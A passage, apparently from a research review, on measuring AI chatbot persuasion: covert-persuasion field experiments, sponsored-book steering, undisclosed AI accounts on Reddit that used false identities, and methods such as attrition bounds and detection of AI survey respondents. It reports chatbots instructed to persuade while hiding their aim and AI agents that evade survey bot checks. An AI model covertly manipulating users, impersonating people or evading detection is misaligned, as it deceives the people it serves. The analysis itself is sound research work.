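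The second figure is very close to the 9.4-point average in the experiment with 19 language models, so Kalla's participants were not unusually hard to persuade, and the policy was not an unusually difficult topic.

These figures come from the abstract, which gives no confidence intervals. If the three groups were the same size and nobody dropped out, the margin of error on the quiet chatbot's effect would be about ±0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier answers. The true effect could then be zero, but it would be unlikely to exceed 0.12, a third of the open conversation's effect.

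### Why the quiet chatbot did so little

The two persuasive groups differed in more than what they knew. One had a conversation devoted to the policy, and the other had ordinary conversations in which the policy might come up often, once or never. The covert arguments could have come in any of the eight weeks, while the open conversation came at the end.

Awareness alone should have made the chatbot that did not disclose its intent more persuasive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling participants about the chatbot's intent roughly halved opinion change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an even larger difference across eight conversation topics. Participants moved 15.3 points towards a manipulative chatbot's goal when nothing revealed the manipulation, but only 3.3 points when the interface pointed out the chatbot's tactics during the chat.

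Some evidence suggests that awareness doesn't matter. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants' conspiracy beliefs dropped by about 11 points when there was no announcement that the AI would try to persuade them. With the announcement, the drop was 1.8 points smaller, but this difference was not detectable. The interval around it runs from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger, so the announcement could have roughly halved the effect, slightly increased it, or done anything in between.

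The experiment with 19 models also hid the aim, and its average effect was about the same as that of Kalla's open conversation, so these results don't suggest that hiding the aim makes arguments ten times weaker. Kalla still describes the existing survey experiments as "overtly persuasive", so "overtly" seems to mean that the conversations are plainly arguments, whether or not anyone has announced their purpose.

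A more likely explanation is that the policy seldom came up. The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the quiet chatbot, including any who never mentioned the policy. If those people did not change their views, the effect on the others must have been larger:

| Share of participants with whom the policy came up | Average effect on those participants, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
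| 40% | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 8% | 0.43 |

The abstract does not give the share of participants with whom the policy came up. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. The share in this experiment may have been lower, because a single economic policy is a much narrower topic and eight weeks is a short time. If the policy came up with fewer than one participant in ten, the quiet chatbot may have been as persuasive as the open conversation for the people it reached.

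Delay alone could explain only part of the gap. If the open conversation's effect had faded over a month as much as the effects in the 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times that of the quiet chatbot. Delay and rare exposure together could explain the whole gap. If a quarter of participants had one conversation about the policy a month before the final survey, and its effect on them started as large as the open conversation's and faded as much, the average effect over all participants would be about 0.035, almost exactly what Kalla found.

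The covert chatbot probably also argued less forcefully. A chatbot that has to avoid suspicion may fit only a sentence or two about a tax into an answer about someone's household budget. *Just the Facts* suggests that this would make it less persuasive, because the AI lost much of its effect on conspiracy beliefs when it had to persuade without facts or counterarguments. An AI that could use both but was not told to persuade had as large an effect as one that was.

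A clean test of awareness would keep the arguments the same and vary only what participants know. Researchers could add a group that reads the quiet chatbot's instructions before using it. They could also add a group that has a single conversation about the policy with no stated aim, to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of how often the policy comes up.

### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a situation in which the topic always comes up. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book from a real catalogue. Participants would receive their chosen book after the study. Software had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. If promotion made no difference, about 20% of participants would choose a sponsored book.

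Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions between groups and told only one group that the chatbot would promote some of the books.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
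| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought had been promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Only 22.3% of people noticed any promotion when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and 14.6% when it was also instructed to hide that it was persuading. Most of those who noticed could name the right books.

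Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one increased the choice of sponsored books by 34 percentage points, and the one that also hid its aim increased it by 14. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim therefore removed about 60% of the effect, presumably because it had to avoid a hard sell, which is easy to notice. Participants in both groups were equally uninformed about the promotion, so the loss came from the chatbot's behavior, not from what the researchers had told them. If political arguments lose a similar share of their effect when made subtly, that would explain part of Kalla's small effect, but nobody has tested this.

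Participants chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the labels may have done nothing or removed as much as a third of the chatbot's effect. They probably did not halve it, as happened after the intent notice for policy opinions. Participants may have seen a "Sponsored" label as a routine part of online shopping. Many seem to have ignored it, since the average detection score was only 35% even though the answers were printed next to the books.

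Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction, because people who had merely gone along with a recommendation should have given the book up readily. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when offered $2. Participants who hardly cared which book they got would also have kept a promoted book as often as any other.

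The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels from the start, which is more evidence that many of them had not taken in the labels.

A smaller study found something similar when a chatbot included advertising in its answers to other questions. In The Media Online, the computer scientists Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin describe how 179 people completed everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that inserted undisclosed advertisements or one that inserted labelled ones. Someone who asked for a diet plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. Half of those who got labelled advertisements said they had not noticed any advertising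 language. Many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, so this is weaker evidence than the choice of a book.

### Why a purchase may be easier to steer than a political view

Even the chatbot that hid its aim clearly affected which book people chose, while the quiet political chatbot had almost no effect on opinions. The most obvious reason is that everyone in the shopping experiment asked for a recommendation and had to pick something. Nobody has tested how much of the difference this explains. A test would require the same covert chatbot to raise a topic with some participants and wait for others to mention it.

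People choosing a book also had no view to defend. Kalla's chatbot argued against an opinion participants already held, and they may have had reasons for it or friends who shared it. A fairer comparison would use a policy participants had never heard of, or a brand of phone they had bought for years. Neither experiment included such a group, so this explanation is also untested.

People may also not have thought hard about which book to choose, because a bad choice would waste an evening at most. Covert steering might work less well when people are choosing a mortgage or a used car, although those who know little about mortgages may depend on the chatbot even more. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with more expensive products.

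The chatbot also controlled most of what participants knew about the books. It chose which ones to show and how to describe them, and participants had to decide before they could ask anyone else. Over eight weeks, people hear about an economic policy from the news, colleagues and perhaps other chatbots. These other sources might cancel the effect of a few slanted answers, but the experiments did not measure what participants heard elsewhere.

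Some evidence suggests that AI's influence varies by topic when the study design stays the same. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a study of 10,101 people in the US, UK and India, who talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, personal finance or health. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. Across the whole study, the AI influenced financial decisions most and health decisions least. The researchers suggest that safety restrictions made the model cautious and repetitive about health, so the difference may reflect how it argued as much as how firmly people held their views.

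The experiments also measured different outcomes, a choice in one case and an attitude in the other. If choices and attitudes are as loosely related as they were in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot that is good at selling books may be no better than others at changing political opinions.

### AI accounts on Reddit

The Zurich researchers ran their experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the original post. If a reply changes the poster's view, they publicly award the commenter a "delta".

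Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts. For each one, language models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of reply:

- A generic reply used only the text of the post.
- A personalised reply also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.
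- A community-style reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-style ones 9%, compared with about 3% for direct replies by the forum's human users. The researchers conclude that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

Posts were randomly assigned among the three kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and human replies, so only the differences among the AI replies are causal estimates. The human figure covers everyone who replied, including people who put little effort into it. The personalised replies still ranked in the 98th percentile when compared with individual users who had a long record of earning deltas. But users chose which posts to answer, whereas the AI accounts answered posts that had passed the researchers' filter.

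The researchers also dropped 583 posts, more than half of the total, because someone later deleted them. If none of those had produced a delta, and deletion was equally common in all three groups, the personalised replies would have succeeded about 8% of the time. That is still well above the human figure, but less than half the reported rate.

Information about the poster's age and politics made no clear difference to how persuasive the AI replies were. Replies in the forum's style were about half as persuasive as generic ones, but they came from a different model, so we can't be sure that the style was responsible. Still, as with the books, the version that should have blended in best persuaded fewer people. Blending in may not have been necessary, as no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

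The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, but the forum's users had not consented to it, and the researchers planned to tell them only once it was over. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they objected to the lack of consent and to the accounts' false identities, which included a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish. The results are available only in a short summary that they wrote while the experiment was running, so outsiders can't check the analysis in detail.

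The posters didn't know there was a researcher to please, and nobody had paid them to read to the end. If the results are right, AI-written arguments can get people to say publicly that they have changed their minds without either incentive, which answers one objection to paid studies.

However, the result applies to people who had asked for counterarguments. Unlike someone who reads the same comment under a news article, they had chosen the topic, set aside time for the replies and joined a forum that treats a change of mind as a success. A delta also doesn't show how far the poster's opinion moved or how long the change lasted. The researchers didn't measure the effect on the many people who read a discussion without taking part, and those readers would be the main audience of a real influence campaign.

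### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk of AI persuasion to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. His result supports this conclusion for one kind of threat, an everyday assistant with a secret political slant. For that threat, the average effect over all users is the right measure, even if the policy came up with only a few of them. An operator who relied on survey experiments would expect an effect about ten times as large as that average.

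The same result suggests that survey experiments are fairly accurate about people who do have the conversation, since Kalla's participants changed their views about as much as those in earlier studies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The field experiment doesn't contradict this finding, but it makes the comparison less useful to a campaign, because an advertisement reaches people who never asked about the policy.

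The conclusion does not necessarily apply to covert AI persuasion in general. Kalla studied a single economic policy, but a slanted assistant could favour one side on every issue for years. No one knows whether many such effects would add up or fade. An operator who wanted faster results could also have the chatbot raise the topic itself or contact voters directly. One American firm that contacts voters directly told CBS News, for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that over 3 million text messages had led to over 35,000 conversations.

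Even an effect of 1 percentage point would matter for a popular assistant, since among 50 million users it would change half a million people's answers. But the effect measured was within the margin of error, so there may have been none, and a rival company's assistant might lean the other way.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further than Kalla and argues that the large effects in studies do not carry over to the real world, where he finds no evidence of them. This lack of evidence is weaker support for his argument because successful covert persuasion can be hard to spot. More than three quarters of the shoppers who met a persuasive chatbot without labels noticed no promotion, and the Reddit accounts went unchallenged for four months. The absence of known cases is evidence against very large effects, which should show up in polls or election results, but it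 is little evidence against effects of a point or two.

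## Inattentive and automated respondents

Many shoppers in the sponsored-books experiment paid no attention to labels printed next to the books. Participants in opinion studies can also ignore a chatbot's arguments, and some now let an AI complete the survey for them. Inattention makes the measured effect smaller than the effect on people who read the arguments. AI respondents could make the measured effect smaller or larger, although audits from 2026 suggest that they are too rare on Prolific to change most results much.

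### How inattention dilutes an effect

Suppose that a share $q$ of participants doesn't read the arguments. Write $E_R$ for the persuasive effect on readers, and $E_N$ for the difference between non-readers in the treatment group and non-readers in the control group. Then

$$\text{measured effect} = (1-q)\,E_R + q\,E_N.$$

If the chatbot moves participants who read its messages by 12 points, but 15% of participants don't read them and give answers that don't depend on the chatbot, the study will measure an average effect of $0.85 \times 12 = 10.2$ points.

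Non-readers who click at random instead of repeating their first rating also give an $E_N$ of zero, as long as they do so in both groups, because random answers have the same average after a chat about cats as after a chat about taxes. Random clicking adds noise, though, so researchers need more participants to detect the same effect. $E_N$ would be above zero if non-readers picked up enough to guess which answer the researchers wanted, and gave it. If they raised their ratings by 4 points, the study would measure an effect of 10.8.

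A chat probably has fewer complete non-readers than a page of text, because participants have to write replies at least loosely related to the chatbot's messages. They can still skim, and someone who reads half of each message counts in the formula as part reader and part non-reader.

Inattention doesn't change the ratio between two persuaders' effects if the same share of participants ignores each of them. But one persuader may be more tiring to read. In the contest between AI and expert humans, the AI's messages were more than five times as long as the elite debaters'. If a quarter of participants gave up on the long messages and a tenth on the short ones, the AI's measured effect of about 12.9 points would correspond to 17.2 among participants who kept reading, and the debaters' 8.3 to 9.2. The AI's lead would then be 8 points in that group, instead of the measured 4.6.

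Paid participants still read far more of a message than people who come across it in daily life. Hackenburg and colleagues list this "captive attention" among the limitations of their petition experiments. If only 5% of the people who receive a campaign's message read it, an effect of 12 points on readers becomes an average of 0.6 points per recipient. The study's 10.2 points would slightly underestimate the effect on attentive people, but would be 17 times the average effect on the campaign's recipients. Removing inattentive participants moves the estimate closer to 12 and further from 0.6, so it helps only if the question is about people who read the message.

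### Attention checks and writing screeners

A typical attention check instructs participants to choose "strongly disagree" whatever they think. A writing screener asks for a few sentences, and researchers exclude anyone whose answer is gibberish or off-topic. The study of 19 language models used both, and used GPT-4 to judge the writing.

In their two studies of AI warnings, Orchinik and Rand recruited 2,361 and 1,555 people, of whom 312 (13%) and 144 (9%) failed attention and bot checks. The researchers apparently excluded these people before random assignment, since they list them before those who left during the opening questions. If everyone who failed had stayed and ignored the chatbot, a 12-point effect among the other participants would have shrunk to 10.4 points overall in the first study and 10.9 in the second. Keeping them would have diluted the effect by at most this much, because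 someone who misses one trick question may still read a conversation that interests them.

Inattentive people can also pass attention checks. In the experiment by König and colleagues, everyone who missed or forgot the note about ChatGPT had passed two of them. Passing a check shows only that someone was reading at that moment, so a study with strict checks can still contain a good deal of inattention.

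### Why the check should come before random assignment

If researchers exclude people who fail an attention check before assigning groups, the exclusions can't depend on the group. This changes who is in the study, but the two groups are still alike on average. Excluding people who fail a check after the conversation can make the groups differ, because the conversation may affect who passes.

Here is an invented case in which the chatbot persuades nobody. Each group has 50 patient people, whose average rating is 60, and 50 impatient people, whose average is 40. The chat about cats is light and everyone passes the check that follows it. The persuasive chat wears people out, and half of the impatient ones fail. After the exclusions, the control group's average is 50 and the treatment group's is

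$$\frac{50 \times 60 + 25 \times 40}{75} = 53.3.$$

The researchers would report a 3.3-point effect even though nobody had changed their mind. If the relationship between patience and opinion were reversed, the same exclusions would hide a real effect.

A safer approach is to keep everyone in the main analysis and separately report the results without participants who failed an attention check. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this in their experiment on the 2024 US election, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Participants who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than those who talked with a pro-Trump one. Without the 65 people who failed the check, the difference was 3.09 points.

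The dilution formula predicts about this much change. The 65 were 2.8% of the 2,306 participants, so even if none of them had read anything, they would have lowered the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. Some of the other estimates fell slightly after the exclusion, as one would expect if the changes were mostly chance.

The petition experiments excluded people who failed an attention check: 73 of the 8,412 already assigned to groups in the first experiment and 66 of 10,317 in the second. If participants took the check before the conversation, the exclusions are harmless. If they took it afterwards, the exclusions could cause the bias described above, but they affected fewer than 1% of participants and so are very unlikely to explain much of a 12.8-point rise in signatures.

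### Dropout that differs between the groups

Participants can also remove themselves from the sample. Opponents of a policy may quit when a chatbot starts to argue for it, but they have no such reason to leave a control chat about cats. The people who finish the persuasive chat will then favour the policy more on average than those who finish the control chat, even if the chatbot persuaded nobody. Researchers can't prevent this differential attrition by moving a question.

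They can calculate how much damage it could have done. Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, give the smallest and largest effects that are compatible with the dropout. Suppose that researchers assign ten people to each group. Eight finish the persuasive chat, and their final ratings average 62. All ten finish the chat about cats, with these ratings:

$$22,\ 30,\ 36,\ 42,\ 46,\ 48,\ 54,\ 58,\ 74,\ 90.$$

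The control group's average is 50, so the effect appears to be 12 points. The method assumes that anyone who finishes the persuasive chat would also have finished the one about cats. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the control group must then include two people who would have left if they had met the persuader. Nobody can tell which two, so the researchers try both extremes:

- If they were the two people with the lowest ratings, the other eight average 56, and the effect is 6 points.
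- If they were the two with the highest ratings, the other eight average 42, and the effect is 20 points.

The effect on people who would finish either chat is therefore between 6 and 20 points. Since the lower bound is positive, dropout alone can't have produced the result. The range is wide because a fifth of the treatment group left and nobody in the control group did.

In AI persuasion studies, dropout rates usually differ much less between groups. In the first study by Orchinik and Rand, 1.2% of the control group and 0.9% of the warned group left after assignment. Dropout was higher in the second study, at 7.9% in the control group, 10.3% among those who read the general warning and 11.6% among those who also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. The difference between 7.9% and 11.6% fell just short of statistical significance (p = .064).

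We can roughly estimate Lee bounds for this comparison. The published margin of error implies that changes in opinion had a standard deviation of about 25 points, if the three groups were of similar size. To match the warned group's dropout, we have to remove the 4% of the control group with either the largest or the smallest changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, this shifts the control group's average by about 2.2 points. The warning's estimated reduction of 3.5 points could then be anything from 1.3 to 5.7, before allowing for chance. So a dropout difference of under 4 percentage points can make a small effect quite uncertain. As a simpler precaution, Orchinik and Rand repeated their pooled analysis without the warned group, and the average reduction hardly changed, from 48.1% to 45.9%.

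Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds to confirm that dropout didn't explain the AI's lead over human persuaders. About 5% of participants in the first experiment and 4% in the second left after being matched with a partner, and more of them left human partners than AI ones.

Even when dropout rates are equal, different kinds of people may have left each group. Opponents might leave the persuasive chat, while people who enjoy an argument leave the chat about cats. Lee bounds can't reveal this, because they assume that the treatment affects dropout in only one direction. Researchers can look for it by comparing the people who finished in each group. In the US election experiment, 6% of participants left after the opening questions, with no detectable difference between conditions. Lin and colleagues found that the remaining groups closely matched on more than 20 characteristics measured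 before the conversation. The groups could still differ on characteristics nobody measured, but with so little dropout, only a very unusual pattern would affect the results much.

### Data quality on different platforms

Most experiments on AI persuasion recruit through Prolific, and some through CloudResearch Connect. Hackenburg and colleagues justify using Prolific in their petition experiments partly by citing a 2022 comparison of platforms by Eyal Peer and colleagues. That comparison predates ChatGPT, so it is evidence about careless people and simple bots but can't show how well a platform keeps out today's AI agents. One of its authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific.

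In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five, each failed by fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the ordinary commercial agents. These tests checked how participants typed, whether they had knowledge that an AI has and most people lack, whether they followed instructions hidden in text that only software would read, and whether they passed Google's reCAPTCHA bot check. Some of the rejected tests had failure rates above 16% among the people. Without the in-person group, the researchers might have mistaken people who failed difficult questions for AI agents.

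They then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted the respondents who failed at least one of the five tests. The last column below gives the estimated share of AI respondents, assuming that 2.4% of people and all AIs on each platform fail at least one test.

| Source of participants | Number | Failed at least one test | Implied share of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% | None |
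| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The samples are too small to rank platforms with similar rates. Prolific's rate isn't significantly different from Connect's or from that of the people tested in person. The calculated shares may also be too high, because people at home can fail by pasting in an answer they have looked up, which the people tested in person had less opportunity to do. The shares would be too low if some agents passed all five tests.

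MTurk's result stands out even with only 100 respondents. It doesn't discredit Mummolo and Peterson's experiments on demand effects, which used MTurk and Qualtrics, because they were published in 2018, years before AI agents could take surveys. MTurk will matter less for new studies, since it announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

### What an AI can do in a survey

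AI has undermined the tests that researchers used to rely on. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that the best practice was once to ask participants to justify an answer in their own words, because bots could tick boxes but could not write sensibly. Language models can write sensibly, so a screener that uses GPT-4 to check whether a paragraph is coherent will remove a person who types nonsense but let through a paragraph by ChatGPT.

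For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes surveys without human help and keeps its answers consistent with an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks across 6,000 trials. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

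The result shows that an agent can complete a survey undetected, but not that many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate has mixed up three situations: a person getting AI help with some answers, an agent completing a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent running its own account on a panel. They think the third would be much harder than passing a single survey, because platforms such as Prolific track identities, devices and behaviour over time.

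The journal *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected this reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. The distinction is still useful, because an identity check makes it harder for one fraudster to run a thousand accounts but does much less to stop a real person with a verified account from opening a survey and letting an AI browser finish it.

### How common AI answers are

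Several teams have tried to measure the problem, and their results range from under 1% to 45% because they counted different things.

The lowest estimate comes from a preprint by Gordon and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and developed the detection tool. The tool flagged all 125 surveys the team had completed with AI and none of the 124 completed by people.

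Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the tool and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier work, so a study without that filter might find more AI. Gordon suspects that even the flagged responses on MTurk came from scripted bots rather than AI chatbots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while real chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures. He told Retraction Watch, "Human data quality is the biggest problem in online research." Natalia Pinzón, who has studied survey fraud and took no part in the research, also sees dishonest people as the bigger problem.

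*Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,201 German residents on Prolific in June 2026 whether they used AI in their work on the platform in general. 6% reported using it to write answers or choose between options, 73% reported no use, and most of the rest reported using it only for small improvements to their wording. Because the question wasn't about a particular study, the 6% can't be read as the share of answers produced with AI. Some people will also not have admitted to using AI, and an agent instructed to pass for human would deny it.

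The highest figure comes from a Prolific pilot in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), where 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open-ended question. Some may only have wanted to translate the question or save their text, but many of the answers read like AI output. One included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Rilla and colleagues also cite a study of a writing task in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used a language model after the researchers had asked them not to.

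These numbers are compatible if few people automate a whole survey but many get help when they have to write something. Persuasion studies require a lot of writing, because participants have to explain their opinion and then keep up a conversation for several rounds. The low rates of complete automation are therefore less reassuring for these studies than for a survey with only sliders and checkboxes.

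### What AI respondents would do to a persuasion estimate

When an AI agent takes part in a persuasion study, two language models argue and the study records the change in the agent's stated opinion. The dilution formula still applies, with $q$ as the share of AI respondents and $E_N$ as the persuasive effect on them. Unlike the effect on inattentive people, $E_N$ could be large here. An agent that keeps to its invented persona's opinions might not change its answers at all, while one that readily accepts good arguments might change them much more than a human would.

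The table shows what a study would measure if the effect on people were 10 points. The three shares are close to the estimates above for Prolific, Connect and MTurk.

| Share of AI respondents | They don't move | They move by 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| 9% | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 22.0 |

On Prolific, even extremely compliant AI agents would add only about a point to the estimated effect, while on MTurk the result would depend mostly on what the agents did. No one has measured how much agents' answers shift in such a study, so researchers can't correct an estimate for them even if they know what share of respondents are agents.

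Zhang and colleagues found that suspected AI responses can distort an average. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, against 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspected AI responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Persuasion experiments are partly protected from this distortion, because a constant bias in the AI agents' answers would affect the treatment and control groups equally and cancel out when the groups are compared.

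Other distortions wouldn't cancel out when conditions are compared. Rilla and colleagues warn that language models may respond differently to different experimental conditions because of patterns in their training data. A model trained on many descriptions of persuasion experiments could identify the design and produce the expected result, which would resemble a demand effect. AI answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which would inflate effects expressed in standard deviations. A 10-point effect is 0.37 standard deviations if the standard deviation of the ratings is 27 points, and 0.5 if it is 20.

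Attention checks can make the problem slightly worse by raising the share of AI agents in the sample. If 4 of 100 recruits are agents and a check removes 13 people but no agents, that share rises from 4% to 4.6%.

A participant who gets help from an AI is harder to classify. If she pastes the chatbot's messages into ChatGPT, copies back its replies and rates the policy without reading either, she is a non-reader. But if she asks ChatGPT whether the chatbot's claims are true, she gets a second opinion that might protect her from persuasion or persuade her further. Using an AI can also mislead the chatbot about what she thinks. In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues gave the chatbot participants' written views to respond to. If an AI had written those views, the chatbot would have spent the conversation answering reasons the participant never had.

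Human persuaders may cheat as well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between humans and AI, some of the persuaders were Prolific workers who could earn a bonus for changing minds. A worker who secretly used ChatGPT would have made humans look more persuasive than they are, so the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone and let human persuaders type only during their turn.

### What the defences catch

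Disabling paste prevents the easiest form of cheating, pasting in an answer from another window, but a person can still retype what an AI has written, and an AI agent can type for itself. According to Rilla and colleagues, paste restrictions and explicit requests not to use AI have both reduced its use to some extent in tests. They also warn that too much emphasis on AI can make participants suspicious. In a persuasion study, participants might then wonder whether their own partner is a machine.

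Bot checks such as reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which the petition experiments used, look for signs that software is operating the browser. They can block known AI agents, but a participant can pass the check personally and then let the agent continue. They also don't stop someone from reading AI answers off a phone. In the platform comparison, adding reCAPTCHA to the other four tests identified no further suspects on Prolific and only 3 more per 100 on MTurk.

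How participants type was the most informative single measure, and it identified every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions. But when a person helped OpenAI's Atlas browser through the survey, Zhang and colleagues detected it only two thirds of the time, even with all five tests, though a flaw in the survey may have lowered that rate. They also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests, and they never detected it.

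That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. This deterrent will weaken as AI gets cheaper, and it never applied to someone willing to pay to distort a result. Researchers can make such an agent harder to build by changing their tests from study to study.

Excluding suspected AI respondents has the same pitfall as excluding inattentive people. If researchers judge participants by how they type during the conversation, they may exclude more people from the persuasion group than from the control group, because a demanding argument about tax policy gives people more reason to ask ChatGPT for help than a chat about cats does. It is better to check how participants type when they explain their opinion in the text box before random assignment. That answer requires enough typing to show a pattern,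 and the persuasion can't have affected it.

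## Who is in the panel and who is missing

Attentive human participants can still be unrepresentative. Everyone on an online panel chose to sign up, is fairly comfortable online and will answer questions for a small fee. This distorts the measured persuasive effect only if the missing people would respond differently to the chatbot. Replications of older survey experiments suggest that such differences are usually small, but experiments on AI and elections suggest that responses vary with trust in AI, age and political involvement.

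### Who joins online panels

Pollsters build a probability-based online panel by drawing people or addresses at random and inviting them to join. People join an opt-in panel, such as Prolific or CloudResearch Connect, by signing up on its website. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) used the same questionnaire with samples of both kinds and found that the opt-in samples were about half as accurate in describing US adults.

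Guerdan and colleagues note that MTurk workers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population. They have also tended to be more liberal. Researchers who run opt-in surveys have found it hard to recruit people with little interest in politics, even with extra effort.

Lin and colleagues recruited about half of the 2,306 participants in their 2024 US election experiment on AI persuasion from Connect and half from Prolific. The two platforms supplied a similar political mix, and overall 46% were Democrats, 38% Republicans and 16% independents. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the typical participant put their chance of voting at 99 or 100 out of 100, whichever candidate they preferred. Many people overstate their chance of voting, but nonvoters, who made up about a third of eligible Americans in 2024, are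 probably scarce in these samples.

Panel members are also experienced at taking surveys. In 2015, MTurk workers often completed dozens of academic surveys in a week. Many people took part in the study of 19 language models more than once. Among Lin and colleagues' American participants, 84% returned for another survey more than a month later. This helps researchers measure how long an effect lasts, but a campaign could not expect a similar response from voters.

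Panels also differ from one another. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compares nine sources with 13,053 respondents in total. According to an outside summary, sources that filled demographic quotas, such as Lucid and Forthright, came closer to a high-quality national survey, even on political attitudes. But their respondents were less attentive, largely because more of them were on their phones. A researcher who chooses a panel for its attentive participants may therefore get a less representative sample.

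### When a skewed panel biases the effect

Let $s_g$ be the share of the sample in group $g$, $t_g$ the same group's share of the target population, and $E_g$ the persuasive effect on that group. The error from having the wrong mix of people is then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_g (s_g - t_g)\,E_g.$$

Suppose that a chatbot moves people who trust AI by 15 points and people who don't by 5, and that the panel contains too many of the first group:

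| | Trust AI | Don't trust AI | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 15 points | 5 points | |
| Share of the panel | 70% | 30% | 12 points |
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% | 9 points |

The study overstates the effect by 3 points. With two groups, the bias is the error in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the two effects, here $0.3 \times 10$. If the chatbot moved both groups by 10 points, the panel's estimate would be correct despite the skew. The bias can also be small when the sample is skewed and the effects differ. If a sample is off by 20 percentage points on a trait that changes the effect by 5 points, its estimate of the average effect is off by only 1 point.

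This is why Pew Research Center's finding is less damaging to experiments than to polls. A poll that estimates support for rent control will be wrong if the panel is more left-wing than the country. An experiment estimates how much a chatbot changes that support, and its estimate can be right even if the panel's initial support is 15 points higher than the country's.

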